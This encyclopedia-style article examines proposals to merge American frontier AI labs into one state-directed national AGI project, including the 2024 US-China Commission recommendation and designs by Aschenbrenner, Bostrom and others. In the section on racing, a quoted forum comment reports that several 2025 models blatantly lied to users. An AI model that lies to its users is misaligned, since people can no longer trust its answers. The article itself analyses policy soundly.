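# State-directed merging of a country's AI labs into one national champion

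## Frontier labs, poles and the forms of state control

In a state-directed merger of AI labs, a government orders, arranges or pays for separate companies to combine their staff, computing power and models under one command. The companies are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best current level of ability. Supporters mostly reason from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States put its atomic bomb research under a single military command. As of December 2026 no government has merged its frontier labs, but politicians and researchers have proposed it, and several governments have taken steps that resemble parts of it.

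Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, chaired the Senate intelligence committee until January 2025. While in that post, he asked at an AI conference in Washington whether merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and possibly Amazon, would serve national security. He noted that the country had run one Manhattan Project, not three. He was thinking aloud and did not introduce a bill. The legislative agenda he presented in July 2026 instead includes promoting competition among its four priorities, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026).

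His list of companies is slightly odd. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build the strongest models, while Microsoft and Amazon matter at least as much for the data centres they own. The cost of frontier AI helps explain why they are included.

### Who develops frontier AI, and why so few can

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models. The research institute Epoch AI includes five developers, chosen by how much compute (computing power for training and running models) they have. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google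 DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (xAI's name after SpaceX bought it). The order of the top two is uncertain because Google DeepMind's range is about 1.0 to 2.5 million.

The cost of frontier AI keeps most others out. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts commitments for later years at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI.

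OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use, mainly from a few very large cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of that probably doesn't go to frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A government that merged only OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore get their researchers and models but still need other companies' hardware, which is presumably why Warner's list includes Microsoft and Amazon.

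Skilled staff are scarce too. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, traces nearly all leading research teams back to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That seems roughly right for the United States but not for China. Gul recounts that DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Companies can also hire the talent they need, but this is expensive. After Meta's disappointing Llama 4 release, Mark Zuckerberg went on what Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* calls a major spending spree for talent.

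China has dozens of AI model developers, even though its companies own little of the world's AI computing power. They owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that the share has been falling. US export controls limit which chips they can buy. If compute alone decided who could compete, one would expect China to have only one or two labs. Gul lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax alongside DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Companies from other industries keep joining them. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and the food-delivery company Meituan followed in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

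It is harder to say how many of these belong at the frontier, and two popular rankings give different impressions. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 in the first week of November 2026, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, as reported by Souissi (2026) in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*. The gap looks small on Arena, where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, 22nd with 1488. Under the Elo formula behind such scores, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. But Arena measures which answers people prefer, not how well a model handles hard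 tasks, so the wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index is probably the better guide for anyone worried about military or scientific uses.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines frontier developers as those with the most compute, or those with less compute whose models are globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese labs. The estimates cover only American companies so far because Epoch AI's researchers know that industry better.

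Allied countries have capable AI developers but, on current evidence, none at the very top. The best known are Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest for intelligence, while Mistral and Cohere stood out for low prices and Cohere also for quick responses. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Some allies do control parts of the supply chain. The Economist's *How nations can secure artificial intelligence* points to chipmaking in Taiwan, memory chips in South Korea and the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

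### What counts as a pole

Much of the argument over merging labs concerns how many poles would remain afterwards. A pole is an actor that can develop and use the most advanced AI without another actor's permission.

The count depends on what one takes the actors to be. Take Epoch AI's five American developers and add four Chinese ones, say Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Counted by company, this world has nine poles. Counted by state it has two, because each of the nine operates under the laws of either Washington or Beijing. Now suppose that Washington merged its five. The company count would fall from nine to five and the state count would stay at two. Two people could agree on every fact here and still disagree about whether the merger had concentrated power. (A weighted measure, in which a small lab counts for less than a large one, would give yet another answer.)

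The words "without another actor's permission" don't quite settle which unit is right. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and Amazon, and from SpaceX, which owns a competing lab. Any of these could refuse to renew a contract. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, makes the broader point that the chain of control runs from models through compute to applications and deployment, across borders, and no organisation holds all of it. On a strict reading, then, no company is a pole, and perhaps no state is either, since even the United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. A more workable reading is that an actor is a pole if no other single actor could stop it quickly. A lab with several competing suppliers of computing power meets that test fairly well.

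It is less clear whether a lab passes the test against its own government. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes control of frontier models as a source of "immense sovereign power" that Donald Trump is unlikely to give up, which suggests counting poles by state. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon points the other way. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems, and after the dispute the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk. Although Anthropic was penalized, it was able to resist, which would have been much harder for an office inside a government department.

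It seems reasonable to keep both the state count and the company count. The state count probably fits a crisis better, when a government might use every power it has. The company count fits ordinary times, and it reflects how many separate managements in a country can refuse a request, which the state count misses. A merger could remove most of those managements without changing the number of states with frontier AI.

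### From contracts to a single command

Governments can gain some control over labs in many ways short of merging them. Some writers call the milder ones "soft nationalisation", meaning that the state increases its control over private labs through contracts, rules, security demands or shares, without fully owning them. The forms below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the state gains | Does the number of separate developers fall? |
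|---|---|---|
| Contracts and subsidies | Use of the models and some influence over what companies build | No, though favouring one company may weaken others |
| Priority orders | First place in the queue for what a company produces | No |
| Security rules | A say over releases, customers or staff | No, unless the cost drives some companies out |
| Minority shares | Part of the profits, sometimes votes | No |
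| Joint project between separate companies | Shared work on an agreed task | Not while each partner still trains its own models |
| Full ownership | Power to appoint and dismiss the managers | Only if the state also combines what it owns |
| Merger under one command | One chain of command over staff, compute and models | Yes |

The US government already uses some of the milder forms of state control. In March 2026 six senators wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft about the terms on which the Defense Department can use their technology. A buyer with that many potential suppliers has some reason to keep them separate, since it can switch to another when one objects. Priority orders draw on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence. A company that receives such an order must serve the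 government first but otherwise operates as before. Executive Order 14409 is the current example of security rules; under it, developers may voluntarily submit frontier models for government review before release. Senator Mark Warner's office complains in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that officials have applied their oversight unpredictably.

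Minority state shareholdings in frontier companies became a topic of debate in mid-2026. Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of big tech* (2026) reports that technology investors who had long opposed government interference were seriously discussing whether these companies should give the state equity. The article also notes a conflict of interest, since the state would be both shareholder and regulator. Minority shares would not by themselves merge the labs, but a state that held shares in several competitors might come to prefer that they compete less.

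For joint projects, the answer in the table depends on the details. In May 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposed a project in which participating companies would be cleared to work on the riskiest research, while every AI company under US jurisdiction would have to follow rules on disclosing research of medium to high risk. Stargate, the data centre venture that Donald Trump helped announce in January 2025, brings together OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, with Microsoft, Nvidia, Arm and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX also taking part. Because these companies remain separate, the venture can be challenged under competition law, which restricts cooperation between rivals. Fortune's *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025) presents a Yale scholar's case that it breaks 135 years of antitrust law.

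A joint project can also gradually become a merger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a public-private partnership, led by the United States and open to its allies, that would conduct most of the largest training runs. Private developers could join it and eventually become fully part of it. Those that stayed outside could build smaller models or adapt existing ones. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first and perhaps, at some point, to nobody else, though the paper does not call this a ban. It describes the result as a drop "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

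A government could use the chip supply to create a single project without merging or buying labs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government that brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks) into one project under its direct control. It argues that if this project took up enough of the available computing power, private frontier training would be effectively impossible. The companies would still exist and keep their owners, but they would no longer be frontier labs.

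A government could also start its own project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as an alternative to nationalising the existing developers or partnering with them. The new project would at first increase the number of developers. That number would fall only later, if the project drew staff and chips away from the others.

### Ownership is not merger

Nationalisation transfers a company's ownership to the state, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of developers. A state could own five labs, each with its own managers, and let them compete for staff and results. It could also push five private companies to merge into one while leaving every share in private hands.

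A call for public ownership isn't automatically a call for a national champion, meaning a company that a government favours so that it can lead at home and compete abroad. For example, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), want the two companies in public hands so that their models serve democratic values over corporate profit. The government could do that with two public labs as easily as with one.

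Companies also merge for their own reasons. On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX, his rocket company, was acquiring xAI, his AI company. Tamsut's *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026) reports that the purpose was to build data centres in space. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) adds that SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that might reach $1.25 trillion. The deal also had a financial motive, because xAI's parent company had billions of dollars of debt, little revenue and well-funded competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) treats the deal as a rescue.

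SpaceX earns a good deal from government contracts, but none of these accounts describes a government ordering, arranging or paying for the merger. The number of American frontier developers stayed at five, because SpaceX had no frontier lab of its own before the purchase. The merger that Warner wondered about would have joined competing labs. Applied to Epoch AI's five, it would combine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving three developers: the merged lab, Meta and SpaceXAI.

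## The 2024 US-China Commission proposal for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme

Warner only wondered aloud about a Manhattan Project for AI. In November 2024 an official American body recommended one in writing.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a 12-member panel that Congress created in October 2000. According to the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), its job is to study what trade with China means for American security, report every year, and recommend laws or administrative action. It can only advise, and it has no money to give AI companies and no power over them. Congress sometimes adopts its recommendations. A 2018 law included many of the panel's 2017 proposals on screening foreign investment, according to the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025).

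The idea of a state-led AGI effort was circulating before the Commission proposed it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in June 2024 that the US government would end up running one.

### What the commissioners recommended

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted to approve, contains 32 recommendations. The first calls on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

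The commissioners' definition of AGI combines two standards that don't fit together well. Such systems would be at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", and they would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first standard is close to the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is much stronger, and many researchers would call a system that met it superintelligence. A programme to acquire AGI needs a clear test of when it has finished, and under this definition a contractor could deliver a system that meets only the first standard.

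The commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally provides money a year at a time, but a company building a data centre wants an assured customer for much longer. They also proposed that Congress direct the defence secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority mark for US defence orders.

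The commission's proposal does not amount to a merger. The commissioners did not name companies to combine, propose public ownership or ask for a single lab. They also did not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme.

The commissioners apparently ask for public ownership or consolidation when they want it, which suggests that they were not holding such measures back in the AGI proposal. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the AGI proposal, also recommends that the US government "seek to vertically integrate" in quantum technology, which would involve it in successive stages from research to sale. A year later the commissioners proposed a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a plan to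 consolidate the federal offices that handle export controls and sanctions.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI idea to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that the programme "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also consisted of contracts with industry.

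Under the proposal, an administration could sign contracts with several labs, or it could give one lab all the money and all the top-priority orders for chips. The other labs might then fall behind without being merged. The DX rating would not by itself determine which of these happens. It would put AI orders ahead of orders for other goods, but two labs that both held the rating would have equal priority.

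The word "acquiring" is also ambiguous. Kuiken told Axios he would rather see the US government "with this capability" than the Chinese government, which suggests the state would in some sense hold the finished system. He did not say whether it would own the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or just buy access, as the Pentagon does now.

### The evidence for a race with China

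The case for a race to AGI depends on a rival also pursuing it. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters when the report came out that China was "racing towards AGI". Critics quickly objected that the report offers almost no support for this in nearly 800 pages, and mentions AGI only where the commissioners recommend building it.

The criticism holds up fairly well. In their findings on China's AI, the commissioners discuss economic growth and military uses such as autonomous vehicles and data processing. They credit China with "mixed success" and say the United States leads in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. The Chinese policies the USCC describes at greatest length are familiar industrial ones, such as targets for the domestic market share of Chinese batteries, robots and phone chips. A government could pursue all of this without an AGI project.

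The commissioners received classified briefings and put some of what they learned into a classified annex. This unpublished material could include better evidence, but nobody outside government can assess it.

The USCC was more open about a similar gap in 2025. When it recommended a national quantum effort, it wrote that it presumed China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and was probably hiding its best work. It stated no such presumption about AGI in 2024, although one would have fitted its reasoning better than Helberg's flat claim.

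Kuiken argued for moving first without waiting for proof. By his account to Axios, he told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. The commissioners also argued that whichever country leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will shift the balance of power and keep the economic benefits for decades. If AGI is such a technology, starting late could do far more harm than starting a race that turns out to be unnecessary.

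DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025 seemed to support Kuiken's view. Randall Schriver, then the panel's vice chair, called the timing "quite helpful" for an administration considering tighter export controls. But DeepSeek is a private company. Its success showed that Chinese developers were closer than many Americans had thought, but it didn't show that Beijing had an AGI programme.

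A weakness of the precautionary argument is that China can make it too. If Chinese leaders were not racing, a publicly declared American race would give them a reason to start. The lead from being first may also be shorter than hoped. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The recommendation includes no safety conditions. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them.

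Even if accepted in full, the case for moving first supports only spending more and starting sooner. It does not establish that the labs should merge, because the commissioners did not address whether one lab would reach AGI faster than several.

### How the Manhattan Project was organised

Kuiken was right that the Manhattan Project relied on contracts, but its contractors worked under a command that has no counterpart in today's AI industry.

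The US Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of it the following month. Groves approved sites, hired contractors and restricted what each group could know about the work of the others. One of his first acts was to secure the right to use the top wartime priority rating. The commissioners wanted a DX rating to serve roughly the same purpose for AI.

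Private organisations did most of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government paid for and owned the plants, and DuPont took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. The companies did not merge, and they kept their ordinary businesses throughout the war, with only their atomic work under a single command.

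This makes the analogy slightly awkward for the 2024 proposal. The recommendation that most resembles the Manhattan Project in legal form is the 2025 one for a government-owned, privately operated drone factory.

The project also pursued several technical routes at once, because nobody knew in 1942 which would produce enough bomb material. Groves and his scientific advisers funded three ways of enriching uranium and reactors to make plutonium. By 1945 the three kinds of enrichment plant were working in sequence, with partly enriched uranium passing from one to the next. When tests in 1944 showed that plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type bomb, the scientists at Los Alamos turned to an implosion design.

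A programme under a single command can therefore still pursue several technical approaches, but one office decides which to drop. Today, if OpenAI gives up on an approach, Anthropic or Google DeepMind can continue with it without asking anyone.

The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and an AGI programme is probably that AI already has a commercial market. Nobody was selling bomb material in 1942, so Groves had no existing business to take over and no other customers to compete with. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is less than OpenAI alone has committed to computing power for 2026. A government that wanted the same position in AI would have to take control of companies that already have shareholders, lenders and paying users.

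The historian Adam Tooze also attributes the difference to what he calls political economy. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he describes an AI race funded by enormous private fortunes and risky debt, and cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Halting the AI companies might well cause a crash. That risk would presumably make any president hesitate to force a merger while the companies are thriving. A crash could change that, since struggling companies are cheaper to buy and less able to refuse.

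In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) is more concerned with who makes the decisions. Gibbons observes that the nuclear comparison has become ubiquitous in AI policy. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But nuclear weapons and AI models are deployed very differently. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, which directly causes destruction, whereas the head of an AI company decides to release a model, which causes harm later if some of its many users misuse it. Gibbons cites two other experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a general-purpose capability.

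A merged national lab would face this problem at once. It could keep selling its models to the public, but then it would not work much like the Manhattan Project. If it stopped selling them, the government would have to replace the revenue and investment that now help pay for the chips.

Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect, which is that it highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. A merger would make the same worry more acute in AI, because one person would decide what to release, whereas several company heads now decide separately. Placing that person under the president would bring some public accountability, but the nuclear example suggests that many people would still be uneasy.

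### From the recommendation to the Genesis Mission

Congress does not appear to have created the programme. In February 2025 Axios reported that legislators were largely occupied with the budget, and it expected work on specific bills to pick up later.

The commissioners stopped prioritising the proposal, at least in public. The USCC made 28 recommendations in November 2025, and the ten it considered most important include national goals for quantum computing and biotechnology but no openly stated AGI programme. On AI, the commissioners concentrated on chips. They wanted advanced chips to include tracking technology, and they wanted the most powerful exportable chips to be rented rather than sold. Customers in countries such as China could then use these chips only through the cloud, where the supplier would have to verify their identity and report suspicious activity.

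Another of the ten key recommendations concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, but its content is classified. It may revive the 2024 proposal in some form or have nothing to do with AGI.

The 2026 report came out on 18 November with 30 recommendations. The AI recommendations described in Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language article *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are mostly defensive. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before use in critical infrastructure, in national security or with sensitive personal data. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity the United States needed. None of the proposals in the article is for an AGI programme.

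The panel's emphasis changed even though the idea's supporters stayed. Schriver now chairs the panel and Kuiken is vice chair. They may see less need for federal money now that the companies are spending so much of their own, although neither has given that as a reason.

*Two Loops* (2026), a March working paper by the USCC's researchers, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about competition in manufacturing. It argues that open models need less computing power to deploy, and that deploying them across Chinese industry generates data that competitors lack. China could therefore gain an advantage even if export controls kept it from training the best models. If this is right, winning a race to AGI would address only part of what worries the commissioners.

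On 24 November 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compares to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order does not set AGI as a goal.

The Genesis Mission mainly combines resources the government already controls. The Energy Department is to build a shared platform from the supercomputers of its 17 national laboratories, scientific data held by federal agencies, AI models trained on those data, and automated laboratories. The mission does have a historical link to the Manhattan Project, since Los Alamos and Oak Ridge date from it and private contractors still run most of the national laboratories for the government.

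AI companies take part by agreement. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies can contribute models, chips or cloud services, but they keep their own staff, model weights and customers, and still compete with one another. The energy secretary can direct the national laboratories to share their computers, but the order gives him no power to make OpenAI and Anthropic train a model together.

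## Designs for a single American AGI project and the arguments against them

The USCC commissioners left the structure of a national AGI programme to the executive branch. Several researchers have described what a programme that combined the labs might look like, though not all of them want one.

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading labs will "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, from lab researchers to former special forces operators, about how to build and protect a national project.

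Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, describe a "US National Project" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and consider it too dangerous to attempt. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to reduce the risks of a single government-controlled project, without taking a position on whether to create one. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, offers a private alternative called AGI Corp, which governments would favour and which would buy up its rivals.

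| Design | Who commands | How companies join | Who owns the result | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | A government chain of command | A "voluntary" merger, or a joint venture under defence contracts | The state keeps military uses; companies later sell civilian ones | The US blocks hostile projects; older open models continue |
| Harris and Harris | The Energy Department supervises; private partners run daily work | A public-private partnership, perhaps with a merger | Investors share revenue from models that are safe to sell | They lose investment to the project; foreign rivals face sabotage |
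| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | The government, in a form left open | Payment, extra compute or legal compulsion | Left open | The project absorbs friendly developers and blocks the rest |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The government, with an expert board that can stop work | Government contracts, possibly compulsory | Left open; the government controls use | They cannot get enough compute for frontier training |
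| Bostrom | The company's own board, under US law | AGI Corp buys them | Shareholders in many countries | They may lose access to chips or fail to get a licence |

### Command, ownership and the terms of joining

Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be a military technology before it is a commercial product. He argues that no company head should have sole command of it, just as none commands the nuclear arsenal. In his view, courts, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for hundreds of years, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs failed their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

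Harris and Harris have less faith in the existing chain of command and warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want checks in place before anyone needs them, including rules on how many people must independently approve a major decision. They also want overseers to talk directly to the researchers, because people in both the labs and the government told Harris and Harris that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn.

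They suggest that the Energy Department supervise the project because it has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear nonproliferation. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such a project well day to day. The government would therefore supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

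Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of larger models and their use inside the project. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy, such as negotiations with adversaries, to others. The president could order an immediate halt, but restarting training would probably require more than a simple majority of the board.

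It is less clear why companies would agree to join. Aschenbrenner compares the merger to the voluntary commitments that AI labs made to the White House in 2023. This is a weak precedent because a company can promise to test its models without giving up its business, staff or owners. He also suggests a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government that works under defence contracts, more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

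Barnett and Scher list inducements that could bring other developers into the project, such as money, help with security, extra compute, less bureaucracy and appeals to patriotism, as well as legal requirements that could compel them to join. They treat the best approach as an open research question. They also leave open whether the government would run one large project or several separate ones under the same authority. Only the single project would be a full merger.

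Harris and Harris focus more on funding. They note that the big cloud companies planned to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of US federal discretionary spending, and conclude that the government could hardly pay for everything. In their design, private investors would finance improvements to the AI and share the revenue from any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

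If the labs merged, the project could divide its revenue in proportion to each company's market value at the time. With three labs worth $500 billion, $300 billion and $200 billion, the largest would get half. However, Google DeepMind has no market value of its own because it is part of Alphabet, and the other labs would have a strong reason to push up their valuations just before the merger. Harris and Harris themselves warn that the arrangement could give companies too much influence over their regulators.

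Aschenbrenner expects companies to earn their money later. He points out that Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He expects the government to keep the military uses of superintelligence, and companies inside and outside the project to develop civilian products once the initial danger has passed.

In Bostrom's design, AGI Corp would be a publicly traded company from the start. Its official backing could let it raise money cheaply to buy competitors, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. People and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom wants to make it hard for Washington to seize the company, so some data centres could be abroad, and those in the United States might run only while enough foreign governments kept sending signed approval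 messages. It is hard to imagine Washington accepting this for a company it considered vital to national security.

Bostrom argues that wide share ownership would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale of inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient would be about 0.96 for a national project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else.

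Both figures describe extreme inequality, and neither accounts for the unequal voting rights in Bostrom's example, where a share can carry one, ten or 1,000 votes. If founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes each, and the public held the rest with one vote each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these vote weights only as an illustration and would prefer voting power to be widespread too, but under such weights a few people could control a company with millions of owners.

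The designs include harsh measures against outsiders. Bostrom mentions restricting competitors' access to chips, or licensing only the official company. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to enforce a ban on hostile states' projects and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits. Harris and Harris go further and want American agencies to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the first day.

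*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares the risks of a national project with those of continued private development under light regulation. Barnett and Scher rate a national project as high-risk for loss of control over AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but low-risk for misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors. They rate private development as high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium-risk for war and authoritarian rule. By these ratings, nationalising the effort would reduce the risk of misuse, increase the risks of war and authoritarian rule, and leave the risk of loss of control high. The ratings are rough judgements by two researchers who favour an international halt. They concede that centralising would make a later halt simpler because fewer developers would have to agree.

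*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on securitisation theory, the study of how leaders come to present an issue as a threat to a nation's survival. It argues that Aschenbrenner's starting point, putting national security first, is dangerous in itself, and that he gives too little thought to a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

### Racing between American labs

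In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether one project would be better than several. They define centralising as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. They use "Western" to mean mostly American, since they treat Google DeepMind as effectively a US company. They also published the article on the forum LessWrong, where the discussion produced several of the best objections.

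A lab that fears losing a race may cut back on safety work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic's safety policy, which allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A merged lab could set and keep to one standard for when to pause, without worrying that a domestic rival would gain by ignoring the danger. Bostrom too sees this ability to pause as the main argument for one company rather than many, although he remains neutral between the two.

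Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between American labs, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can also race each other, and the government could restrain separate labs through regulation. Competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinise their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. It may lead them to build safer products, provided that customers want such products and can recognise them.

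The size of the benefit therefore depends mostly on how well regulation would work without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson think it is "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of domestic racing, though they admit that good regulation is hard in such a young field. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be far too slow once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The people in charge would have to decide within days whether to delay a training run based on ambiguous warnings, which he thinks is more like fighting a war than setting safety standards.

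In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that in 2025 several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Someone who appears to be Davidson replied that this was evidence against the good effects of competition, but only weak evidence, because a typical government-led project probably wouldn't do much better. The same person had also become more worried about racing because of other conversations.

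Merging could reduce the pressure to race in a second way. Combining the labs' computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, unless China responded by speeding up as well. But the merged lab might not use that time. Hadshar and Davidson point out that politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it harder to accept a pause, even with a longer lead.

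### Theft of model weights

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a government project. Whoever steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and he thinks no private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. Harris and Harris write that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. They rely partly on anonymous insiders, so outsiders can't easily check how bad the situation is.

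Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each and closer help from the government. They are less sure that its model weights would be stolen less often, since it might also attract earlier and more serious attacks.

A merged project could also grow. In one hypothetical from the discussion, the government combines three labs of 100 employees each into one project, then expands it to 1,000 people to beat China. There would be one organisation to guard instead of three, but more than three times as many people who could leak something or work for a foreign government.

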